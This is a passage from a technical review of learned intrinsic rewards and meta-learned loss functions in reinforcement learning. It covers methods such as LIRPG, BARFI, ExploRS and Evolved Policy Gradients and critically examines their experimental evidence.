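Using one batch for both factors introduces an error that these averages leave out. Suppose both actions now have an outer reward of 1 and the agent already takes the first one 90% of the time. Neither action is better, so with separate samples for the two factors the gap would not change on average. But if the agent draws one action and uses it in both factors, the gap moves on average by 0.072 towards the rarer action. The sampled action's gradient is multiplied by itself, so the product is always positive, and it is much larger for the rarer action (0.81 against 0.01). Larger batches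 shrink this error, and so does subtracting an estimate of the usual return, as the agents in the experiments do. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) makes the more general objection that reusing samples in a random environment can make the noise in the two factors highly correlated.

### Fifteen Atari games and five simulated bodies

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a policy gradient algorithm that also trains a value network to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. They tested it on 15 Atari games where A2C was known to do well but not to learn so fast that there was little left to improve. Each agent played for 50 million steps, with 5 runs per game. The agents with a learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% of the human score on 9 of them. On every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, they also beat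 A2C agents given a constant bonus for staying alive.

The comparison with plain A2C was uneven, though. Zheng and colleagues searched six values of $\kappa$ and four values of another setting for the learned reward and reported the best result for each game, while A2C ran with its default settings. If they tried all 24 combinations and the learned reward had no effect, the best of the 24 would still beat a single baseline on about 24 games in 25, and would win on all 15 games slightly more than half the time. Winning on every game is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward helps, and the size of the gains matters more.

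Zheng and colleagues froze a trained agent and its reward for each game and recorded 100,000 steps of play. For most actions, the learned reward varied a good deal from one moment to another, so it was more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent also chose actions with a higher average learned reward more often, as one would expect if the reward was driving the policy.

The experiments on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, are more convincing because Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for all five simulated bodies. The base algorithm was PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. To make the task harder, they gave the agent the accumulated outer reward only once every 20 steps. Over 10 runs of a million steps each, LIRPG significantly improved on PPO for four of the bodies and did worse on the fifth, the four-legged Ant.

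Other agents were trained on the learned reward alone, so the outer reward could affect the policy only through $\eta$. On three of the five bodies, these agents did about as well as agents trained on both rewards. They did worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus could not have produced these results, since it carries no information about moving forward. But the reward kept changing as the agent improved, so the experiment does not show whether the final reward could train a new agent from scratch.

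### Learning how far ahead to look

A meta-gradient can tune other parts of the return that the agent maximises, besides the reward. Xu and colleagues tuned the discount factor $\gamma$ and the bootstrapping parameter $\lambda$. Bootstrapping means replacing the later part of an observed return with the agent's own value estimate. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent relies on the estimate after a single step, and at $\lambda = 1$ it relies on the rewards it received.

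In a small example with a chain of ten steps, half the transitions always give a reward of 0.1 and the other half give random rewards that average zero. When each state had its own discount factor, meta-gradient learning set it high at the reliable steps and low at the noisy ones, which cut the noise out of the return.

The method takes an update on one sample of experience and judges the new parameters on another. With $f$ for the agent's update, so that $\theta' = \theta + f(\theta,\eta)$, the effect of $\eta$ on the parameters builds up over successive updates:

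$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\Big)\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \eta}$$

The matrix $\partial f/\partial\theta$ is too large to compute in practice, so Xu and colleagues replaced the whole first term with $\mu$ times the running total, where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1. In the Atari experiments they set $\mu = 0$, which leaves only the effect of the latest update, as in LIRPG. They needed no extra experience, because each trajectory served both as training data for the agent and as test data for updates made on other trajectories.

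As in LIRPG, the value network learns to predict a return whose definition keeps changing, so its predictions can lag behind. To address this, Xu and colleagues gave the current $\eta$ to the policy and value networks as an extra input. Across 57 Atari games, an agent with a learned discount reached a median of 183% of human performance without that input and 267.9% with it. An agent with no meta-gradient reached 211.9%.

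Someone also has to choose a discount factor for the outer objective. Xu and colleagues tried two values, each time using the same value for the fixed agent and for the outer objective of the meta-learning agents. The table gives median scores as a percentage of human performance after 200 million frames. Test episodes began either from a position in a human's game or after a random number of idle steps.

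| Start of episode | Chosen discount | Nothing learned | $\gamma$ learned | $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human position | 0.99 | 144.4 | 233.2 | 221.6 |
| Human position | 0.995 | 211.9 | 267.9 | 292.9 |
| Idle steps | 0.99 | 191.8 | 280.9 | 242.6 |
| Idle steps | 0.995 | 257.1 | 275.5 | 287.6 |

Learning the discount helped in every row, but setting it by hand also gave much of the gain over the original agent. When games started from human positions, changing a fixed discount from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the score by 67 points. The meta-gradient agents also did better with 0.995, except in one comparison where 0.99 was slightly better, so the meta-gradient reduced the need for tuning but did not remove it. Learning $\lambda$ alone made little difference and sometimes hurt.

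### Correcting a bonus that may be wrong

LIRPG starts from a network with random weights and has to discover everything about a useful reward. Designers often have some idea of what helps, only not a reliable one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the designer supply a shaping reward $f(s,a)$ and learned how much to trust it:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a;\eta)\, f(s,a)$$

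The weight $z$ can differ for every state and action. A positive weight keeps the bonus, a zero weight removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The agent maximises $\tilde r$, and the outer loop tunes $\eta$ so that the resulting policy earns more of the true reward $r$. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation depends on the result of another.

Hu and colleagues tried three ways to get the gradient. One feeds the weights into the policy as an input, so the gradient passes directly through the policy network. Another differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The third also tracks how earlier updates depended on $\eta$, using the same kind of recursion that Xu and colleagues found needed too much computation.

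Hu and colleagues tested the methods on cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The designer's bonus was deliberately wrong and took 0.1 from the agent whenever it pushed the pole back towards vertical. Agents that added the bonus to the true reward did badly throughout training. With continuous actions, the two methods that differentiate through policy updates learned negative weights for the bonus and kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what PPO reached without any bonus. The method that feeds the weights to the policy reached about 130. When they restarted the agents with the learned weights, the agents learned faster and reached better policies than plain PPO.

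This correction was easy, however, because the bonus was wrong in the same way everywhere. A baseline that learned one weight for all states and actions beat all three methods on both the harmful bonus and a helpful one. The more flexible weights did best only when Hu and colleagues used a bonus that was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left.

### Differentiating at the end of learning

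All these methods evaluate a reward mainly by its effect on the next one or few updates. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that work on tuning within a single lifetime usually takes one inner step before each outer update, and that some later studies got better results with several. Differentiating through more steps takes more memory, because the program has to store each one.

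Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoided storing the steps by differentiating at the point where learning stops. Their method is called BARFI. Let $g(\theta,\eta)$ be the policy gradient under the learned reward. Once the agent has converged, $g = 0$. If $\eta$ changes slightly, $\theta$ has to move so that $g$ stays at 0, which gives

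$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \eta} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\eta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \eta}$$

The formula does not include the path the agent took to reach this point. Inverting the matrix directly would take far too much computation for a neural network, so BARFI approximates the result with a series of products that take less computation.

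In the two-action example, a small bonus for keeping the policy random, equal to 0.1 times its entropy, makes the agent settle at a finite $\theta = (R_1 - R_2)/0.1$. A small increase in $R_1$ then moves the final $\theta$ by ten times as much, and the meta-gradient at the start is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, against 0.0625 for the single step. The two gradients have the same sign here, but they can disagree in longer tasks, because a reward that helps the next update may lead the agent to a poor policy later. BARFI's formula requires the agent to have converged, which Gupta and colleagues assume.

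BARFI blends the outer reward with the designer's bonus using weights that vary by state, and adds a learned term. It also learns the agent's discount factor, with a penalty on high values. Without this penalty, a reward that ignores the bonus could be just as good a solution. The penalty makes the outer loop favour rewards that let a shortsighted agent do well by giving useful feedback promptly.

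Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with adding the bonus directly and with potential-based shaping. On cartpole, where the best possible score was about 500, the bonus rewarded agreement with either a good policy or a poor one. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the bonus rewarded either a known good strategy or going fast.

| Method | Cartpole, good advice | Cartpole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, speed |
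|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Bonus added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Potential-based shaping failed on good advice and succeeded on bad advice because it gives an agent a small penalty for following the advice twice in a row. The penalty arises because each step's shaping term is $\gamma$ times the next bonus minus the current one. The guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover this case, because the bonus depended on the action. Gupta and colleagues proved that even with a proper potential, shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make its estimates noisier. This is the policy gradient counterpart of Wiewiora's result for Q-learning.

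One grid world gave an outer reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, while agents trained on the sum of the two rewards could circle to collect the bonus repeatedly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, Gupta and colleagues made the usual penalty for effort four times as large. Agents trained on the plain sum of the rewards then stopped making progress, but agents trained with BARFI still made progress. So did agents trained with a version that differentiated through every stored update, though its memory and computing needs grew with the number of updates.

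A learned reward can also make up for flaws in the learning algorithm, as Sorg's rewards did for shortsighted planners. Most policy gradient implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ that the theorem requires. This lets them learn from less experience, but the update is then not the exact gradient of any objective. Gupta and colleagues proved that some combination of reward and discount makes the flawed update equal to the correct one, though the proof does not show whether BARFI will find that combination.

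### When the agent never sees a reward

Every term in LIRPG's meta-gradient is multiplied by the outer return $G_t^{\text{out}}$. If the agent has never earned any outer reward, the meta-gradient is 0 and $\eta$ does not change, so the learned reward does not help in tasks where outer reward is hard to find, which is where it would be most useful. BARFI can at least use the designer's bonus.

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, presents a remedy called ExploRS (Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping), which he first published with Kamalaruban and Singla in 2022. The agent trains on a sum of three terms:

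$$r(s,a) + R(s,a;\eta) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ counts visits to states like $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The last term is large in unfamiliar states, so the agent explores before it has found any outer reward. Once it has found some, the learned term can steer it. The agent needs both terms, because with only the novelty bonus it may keep visiting unfamiliar but useless states after it has found the goal.

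ExploRS also does not require the agent to use policy gradients. Devidze derived the update for $\eta$ from a simplified stand-in learner that takes one policy gradient step with a short planning horizon, so the outer loop can tune the reward for an agent that learns another way, such as by Q-learning. But $\eta$ improves the stand-in's update, which may differ from the real agent's.

Devidze tested ExploRS on a chain of states, a grid of four rooms and a corridor where the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal. He ran each with and without distracting states. He reports that ExploRS sped up learning, and he analysed its benefit theoretically for a family of chains. These environments are small enough for visit counts to work well. In a task with very many states, how well they work would depend on how the designer groups the states.

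### Searching for rewards without a meta-gradient

Recent work keeps the bilevel structure but changes how the outer loop searches or what it measures. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) combines several scores for each piece of a generated text into a reward. The outer loop picks the weights on those scores by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next. This avoids differentiating through the agent's learning, but each trial requires further training, so the method suits a reward with few parameters.

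*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the agent with a shaped reward on one group of environments, and its outer loop scores the resulting policy on a separate group of validation environments. Helping the agent memorise its training environments therefore doesn't improve a reward's score. LIRPG, by contrast, tunes and evaluates its reward on the same task.

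In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt a reward during training, including bilevel shaping, and finds no settled account of how fast a reward can change before it destabilises the agent learning from it. Xu and colleagues had already encountered this kind of instability in their agents when the value networks were not given the current discount.

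## What can a reward learned over many training runs encode?

LIRPG adjusts its reward while one agent learns, so the reward suits that agent at its current stage of training. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied whether a reward can hold knowledge that helps a new agent learn from scratch. They trained a single reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a random task and a policy with random weights, and the agent trains only on the learned reward. Only the reward's parameters $\eta$ carry over to the next lifetime, so a new agent can benefit from earlier lifetimes only through the reward.

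### A reward that depends on the whole lifetime

Let $h_t$ be the history of a lifetime up to step $t$, meaning every state, action, outer reward and episode ending so far. A recurrent network computes the learned reward $R(h_t;\eta)$ from this history, one step at a time. The agent's policy chooses actions from the current state alone, but the network's memory carries over between episodes, so the reward for reaching a place can depend on what happened there ten episodes ago.

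The outer loop maximises the lifetime return, which is the discounted sum of outer reward over all $T$ steps of a lifetime:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,M}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The average is over random initial policies $\theta_0$, environments $M$ drawn from the task distribution, and the resulting histories $h$. This is the optimal reward problem with the lifetime return as the designer's score.

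To get the gradient, Zheng and colleagues treat the whole learning process as one policy. The agent's parameters $\theta_t$ are the product of $\theta_0$ and all the updates so far, which depend on the history and on $\eta$. The probability of the next action is therefore a function of the history with $\eta$ as its parameters, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t^{\text{life}} \Big(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

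Here $G_t^{\text{life}}$ is the outer return from step $t$ to the end of the lifetime. When this return is high, the gradient changes $\eta$ so that the earlier updates would have made the action at step $t$ more probable. LIRPG reuses one batch, but Zheng and colleagues evaluate each new policy on the next trajectory, so the same random action no longer appears in both factors.

Computing $\partial\theta_t/\partial\eta$ exactly would mean differentiating through every update since the start of the lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through only five. In the longest of their tasks, five updates cover 80 steps of a lifetime that can last 500,000. The outer reward in such a short window says little about whether the agent is learning anything useful. So they train a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\psi$, to predict from the history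 how much outer return is still to come. The return in the meta-gradient becomes

$$G_t^{\text{life}} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V_\psi(h_{t+n})$$

The value function accounts for outer reward that arrives after the window, but it does not restore the missing derivatives. A learned reward can influence the policy's parameters hundreds of updates later, and the truncated gradient leaves out that influence.

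The outer loop's horizon is also shorter than "lifetime" suggests. Zheng and colleagues set the outer discount factor to 0.99, so an outer reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. In worlds where episodes last at most 10 steps, that horizon still covers dozens of episodes.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues built four small worlds, each with a different regularity that the reward could encode. In each world they updated $\eta$ 200,000 times, running 64 lifetimes in parallel, and then trained new agents on the learned reward.

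| World | Longest episode (steps) | Episodes per lifetime | What the agent has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 100 | 200 | Which cell in four rooms is the invisible goal |
| Random ABC | 10 | 50 | Which of three objects is worth most |
| Key-Box | 100 | 5,000 | Which of three boxes is worth most, and how to open one |
| Non-stationary ABC | 10 | 1,000 | Which of three objects is worth most at the moment |

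Two baseline agents learned from the outer reward alone, one to maximise the return of each episode and the other to maximise the lifetime return. Two other baselines added an exploration bonus to the outer reward. One used a count-based bonus, like the novelty term in ExploRS, and the other used ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module), which gives a larger bonus when a learned model predicts the result of an action badly. Each learning curve is an average over 30 random seeds.

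The baselines had no training before their lifetimes began, while the learned reward for Random ABC was trained over roughly 256 million steps for use in lifetimes of at most 500 steps. The curves therefore show that a reward can store useful knowledge about a family of tasks, but not that learning a reward is more efficient overall than learning without one.

**Empty Rooms.** The goal stays in one place for a whole lifetime and moves between lifetimes. Agents trained on the learned reward learned faster than agents trained on the outer reward or with the count-based bonus. Zheng and colleagues mapped the learned reward over one agent's first 3,000 steps. It favoured places the agent had not visited until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight to the goal. The count-based and ICM bonuses also sent the agent to new places, but they kept doing so after it had found the goal.

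Zheng and colleagues conclude that curiosity can emerge when it is useful for the tasks. The result also fits the narrower description that the learned reward reflected its training lifetimes, each of which had exactly one goal, which could be anywhere. If some lifetimes had a second, better goal, a reward that ended exploration at the first would work poorly.

In Random ABC, each lifetime has its own values for the objects A, B and C. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Reaching any object ends the episode. Always going to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A and C once each and then keeping the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from the third episode on. Trying A earns 0.25 less than going to C on average, because A's expected value is 0, and the agent makes up the difference within two episodes.

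Agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, then repeats the better of the two. For an example lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, Zheng and colleagues added up the learned reward along a path to each object. In the first episode, the total was highest for A. In the second, it was highest for whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried. In the third, it was highest for A again. The total for B was negative throughout.

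Zheng and colleagues treat the hand-written strategy as an upper bound, but a slightly better strategy exists. In the quarter of lifetimes where A is worth more than 0.5, C cannot be worth more than A, so the agent has no reason to try C. The example does not show whether the learned reward reflects this, because A was worth only 0.2.

**Key-Box.** The objects are now boxes, and the agent has to pick up a key before it can open one. Picking up the key earns no outer reward. The positions of the agent, key and boxes change every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the outer reward did not learn to open any box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost optimally.

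Zheng and colleagues interpret the reward as capturing a causal relationship between the key and the boxes. The learning curves show only that the reward gets agents to fetch the key and then try the boxes. A reward given only for picking up the key would do the same, since the key was necessary in every lifetime. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require a test in a world where some boxes open without the key.

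In **Non-stationary ABC**, A is initially worth 1, B −0.5 and C −1, and A and C swap values every 250 episodes. Agents trained on the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the baselines. A few episodes before the swap at episode 500, the learned reward for going to the currently best object turned negative, and the agent's choices became more random. An agent that is less committed to the old best object will try the new one sooner after the swap.

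The swaps always came at the same episodes, so the apparent foresight in this plot could come from a network that had learned to count episodes and timed the penalty that way. Zheng and colleagues did not train agents with the penalty removed, so it is unclear how much of the faster recovery the penalty explains.

### Why the history and the lifetime return matter

When Zheng and colleagues gave the reward network only the current step instead of the whole history, performance dropped in all four worlds. Such a network cannot make the reward depend on whether the agent has already searched a room or tried an object, so it cannot reward exploring first and stopping later. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports a similar need for memory in agents with no learned reward. Agents trained to maximise the outer reward alone explored only when they had a memory and the tasks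 had recurring structure.

The second replacement made the outer objective the return of a single episode. This hurt performance in Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC, but not noticeably in Empty Rooms. In the first three, reaching an object or opening a box ends the episode, so a test that goes badly uses up the whole episode. Within one episode, trying A earns 0 on average and going to C earns 0.25, so the outer loop learns a reward that discourages trying A, even though the benefit of trying it comes in later episodes. In Empty Rooms, the agent can search many cells and still reach the goal in the same episode, so searching already raises the episode return.

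Zheng and colleagues say that the lifetime value function was crucial. But their comparison changes the objective and the value function together, so it does not show how well the lifetime return would work without that value function.

### A reward network trained as an agent

The derivative $\partial\theta_t/\partial\eta$ exists only if the agent learns by differentiable updates, and computing it takes memory for every update in the window. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, avoid it by treating the reward network as a reinforcement learning agent in its own right. Its action at each step is the number it gives the inner agent as a reward. It samples this number $\rho_t$ from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the history, so each possible reward has a probability density $p_\eta(\rho_t \mid h_t)$. The simplest form of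 the outer gradient is then

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t^{\text{life}}\, \nabla_\eta \log p_\eta(\rho_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient with rewards in place of actions, and Pappalardo and colleagues use the PPO version of it. The formula has no term for the inner agent's learning, which is, for the outer loop, part of an environment that responds to rewards in an unknown way. The inner agent can therefore use any learning algorithm, and longer lifetimes need no extra memory for derivatives.

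The drawback of the black-box method is noise. A meta-gradient captures how raising a certain reward would make a certain action more probable, whereas the black-box method has to estimate this by trying slightly different rewards and comparing the resulting lifetimes. Because a reward has no effect until the next policy update, Pappalardo and colleagues reduce the noise a little by not crediting it with any outer reward that arrives before then. They did not compare their method with a meta-gradient method, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

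The tests used MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each new agent trained for only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, with one round of PPO updates after every four episodes. The outer loop used detailed rewards that measure progress, but the reward network received only a signal for success or failure and could not see where the goal was. On reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained directly on the detailed rewards. Agents trained on the success signal alone made almost no progress. The learned rewards did equally well on new goal positions, but much worse on new kinds of task. These results are averages over three seeds for the learned reward and five for the baselines.

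The learned signal does not have to be a reward to produce the gain. In the usual algorithm, a reward at one step changes the credit for all the actions before it. Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a network to output a separate score for each action, called an advantage, which the PPO update used directly. It did slightly better than the learned reward, but the difference was statistically significant only on a button-pressing task and on the training tasks of a ten-task benchmark.

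Pappalardo and colleagues measured success rates but did not examine what the network had learned to reward. The network might have stored where goals tend to be, or a general way of searching for them.

### Reading a learned reward

Zheng and colleagues studied their reward network by plotting its output, but a plot of rewards can mislead. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) give a theoretical reason in *BAMDP Shaping*. They treat the agent's whole history as its state, so that an optimal policy is an optimal way of learning. The value of a state is then the value of the agent's information plus the value its position would have if it had learned nothing. In Random ABC, a trip to an untried object is valuable for the information it provides. They also extend the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell to histories, showing that adding $\gamma\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$ to the reward, for any function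 $\Phi$ of the history, leaves the optimal way of learning unchanged.

Two learned rewards can therefore look quite different on a plot and still favour the same behaviour. The Random ABC plot is less prone to this problem than the map of Empty Rooms because it sums the reward along each path, and most of the added terms cancel in that sum.

A reward that looks like curiosity does not guarantee good exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents one simple environment in which a policy can maximise a count-based or prediction-error reward, among others, and still gather less useful information than another policy would.

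An alternative is to make the reward simple enough to read directly. In Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, the reward has only twelve parameters. Metoyer gave the agent four needs, each between 0 and 1: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event lowers its need, and some needs grow back over time. With $n_k$ for the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight, the intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in

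$$V(n) = \sum_k w_k n_k^2$$

The agent trained on the sum of this reward and the task reward. Metoyer searched for the parameters that gave the highest success rates over training on two small grid worlds with keys and doors. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other drew 120 using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples new candidates around the best earlier ones.

Each need starts at 0.5, so the winning parameters translate into payments for the first event of each kind at the start of an episode:

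| First event | CMA-ES winner | Random-search winner |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | Slightly negative |
| Door or box | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the CMA-ES winner, only the need for new views recovers, so each of the other three events is rewarded once per episode. Its column suggests that dropping things is the most important part of these tasks, while the other column suggests that neither dropping things nor picking them up matters much. Metoyer's tests, publicly preregistered before the search began, showed no advantage for the CMA-ES winner on the two training tasks. Its average success rate was lower on one (0.837 against 0.867) and higher on the other (0.349 against 0.294). These results do not prove that the two rewards are equally good, and the CMA-ES winner did better on a third task that was not used in the search.

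Metoyer labels tests fixed in advance separately from patterns noticed afterwards, and one of the later patterns may be misleading. Across all 240 candidates, reward functions that gave a bonus for drops scored higher on average than those that did not, 0.296 against 0.201. Among the random candidates alone, they scored lower, 0.105 against 0.171. Metoyer's untested explanation is that CMA-ES kept sampling near its early winners, so features those winners shared became common whether or not they helped. Bonuses for doors and boxes went with higher scores in both groups, so the evidence that they helped is stronger.

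Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for schedules for changing the weights on three bonuses during training. The bonuses rewarded causing any change, visiting new states, and being near the goal. On two grid worlds, all four evolutionary algorithms produced schedules that gave novelty the largest weight at the start. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba contrasts this with human development, in which infants become interested in causing effects before they become interested in novelty.

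The evidence for that comparison is thin. Each candidate schedule was used to train only one agent, always with the same random seed. In one of the two worlds, the best schedule was among the first 12 candidates, so evolution contributed nothing. Two of the algorithms ended with schedules that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba describes as identical, but agents trained with them had average returns of 0.902 and 0.755. The plots show each weight as a share of the total, so schedules that look the same can differ in overall size, which may explain the gap.

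A reward can also look sensible and still be of little use. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evolved reward program for a grid-world task that gave bonuses for milestones and changed its guidance with each phase. Agents trained on it succeeded 2% of the time. The problem was what the agents could observe, and a search that changed only the observations reached 99% success.

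Rewards can be compared by the behaviour they produce. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) trains one policy on each reward in a population, then scores every policy under every reward. It treats two rewards as similar if their policies earn similar scores across all the rewards, however different their code.

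## Can the whole loss function be learned?

A learned reward changes only the weights $G_t$ in the loss that a policy gradient agent minimises:

$$L = -\sum_t G_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A learned loss replaces the whole expression with a network $L_\eta$. Its inputs include the agent's experience and the policy's current output, and the agent updates $\theta$ by gradient descent on $L_\eta$.

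### What a loss can express

Suppose an agent picks a number $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 0$ and standard deviation 1, and the best choice is 1. With the reward $-(a-1)^2$, the policy gradient moves $\mu$ by the reward times $(a - \mu)$. On average this moves $\mu$ by +2, towards the best choice, but a single sample of 0.5 moves it by $-0.25 \times 0.5 = -0.125$, away from it. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - 1)^2$ moves $\mu$ by +1 whatever number the agent picked. The reward and the loss favour the same behaviour, but the loss gives an update with no sampling noise.

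A loss can also depend on the policy's output, so it can slow changes to a nearly deterministic policy or keep a policy random early in training, whereas a reward computed from states and actions is the same whatever the policy's probabilities are. A loss can give each action its own credit too, as Pappalardo and colleagues' learned advantage does. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) argue more generally, in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, that learning a loss includes learning how to turn experience into a gradient, which methods that learn a reward normally leave fixed.

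This freedom allows useless losses, such as a constant, which is already at its minimum and gives the agent nothing to learn from. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that these methods typically avoid this by tying the loss to an objective measure of task performance, which serves as an outer objective.

### How Evolved Policy Gradients works

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced EPG. For each step, its loss network takes in the state, the action, an end-of-episode flag, the policy's current action probabilities and the output of a small memory unit. A buffer holds the last 512 or 1,024 steps. Temporal convolutions, which slide learned filters along the buffer, compress it into a summary of 32 numbers. A small network then combines this summary with the data for each recent step and outputs that step's loss.

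The memory unit is a layer of 32 units with a constant input, so its output depends only on its weights. The gradient of the loss updates these weights along with the policy. The loss can therefore store information in them and use it after the buffer has dropped the original steps.

In the inner loop, a worker draws a random environment from the task distribution and starts a policy with random weights. Every 32 to 128 steps, it updates the policy on the latest batch:

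$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\pi_\theta, \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the recent experience. A lifetime lasts between about 8,000 and 65,000 steps, depending on the task. The worker then runs the finished policy three times and reports the average return. Poor episodes early in the lifetime don't lower this score, so the outer loop can favour losses that make an agent explore first. Zheng and colleagues' lifetime return, in contrast, counts what the agent loses while exploring.

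The final return is not an explicit function of $\eta$, so Houthooft and colleagues used evolution strategies. In each round, or epoch, the outer loop draws $V$ vectors of random numbers $\epsilon_v$, adds each one to $\eta$ at a small scale $\sigma$, and trains agents with the resulting losses. With $F$ for the average final return of the agents trained on a loss, the update is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\, \frac{1}{V\sigma} \sum_{v=1}^{V} F(\eta + \sigma \epsilon_v)\, \epsilon_v$$

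The update to $\eta$ is based on the sum of the noise vectors, each weighted by its score. Suppose $\eta$ is a single number, $\sigma = 0.1$, and the two noise values are +1 and −1. If the scores are 110 and 90, the sum is $110 - 90 = 20$, and dividing by $2 \times 0.1$ gives a slope of 100. The code uses each score's rank instead of its value, so a single extreme return cannot dominate the update.

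Houthooft and colleagues used 256 workers and 64 noise vectors, so each noisy loss trained four agents, each in its own random environment. Averaging over the four reduces the advantage of a loss that happened to get an easy environment. The outer loop ran for 5,000 epochs and trained 1.28 million agents from scratch. For the simplest tasks, with lifetimes of about 8,200 steps, the total is over 10 billion steps. The longer preprint of *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) gives about 196 million steps per worker for the RandomReacher task, or 50 billion in total. With that task's settings, 5,000 epochs would take 328 million steps per worker, so the run may have been shorter.

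A network with random weights gives agents useless gradients at first. Houthooft and colleagues therefore mixed in PPO's hand-made loss:

$$\hat L = (1 - w)\, L_\eta + w\, L_{\text{PPO}}$$

The weight $w$ fell from 1 to 0 over the first 500 epochs, after which agents trained on the learned loss alone. A NIPS reviewer of *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) asked whether EPG fails without this help. The published paper does not report that test.

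### Results on the tasks it was tuned for

The experiments used seven families of simulated robot tasks. After tuning the loss on one family, Houthooft and colleagues froze it and trained new agents on newly sampled tasks from that family.

| Task family | What varies between lifetimes | What tells the loss the goal at test time |
|---|---|---|
| RandomHopper, RandomWalker | Gravity, friction, body mass and limb thickness | Nothing: the goal is always to move forward |
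| RandomReacher | Limb lengths | The target's location |
| Fetch | The target's location | The target's location |
| DirectionalHopper, DirectionalHalfCheetah | Whether forward or backward movement earns reward | The reward |
| GoalAnt | The target's location and the ant's starting rotation | The reward, according to the appendix, or the target's location, according to the main text |

In four of the seven families, the new EPG agents learned without any reward. They still learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO agents that received the reward, and they also beat PPO on the other three families.

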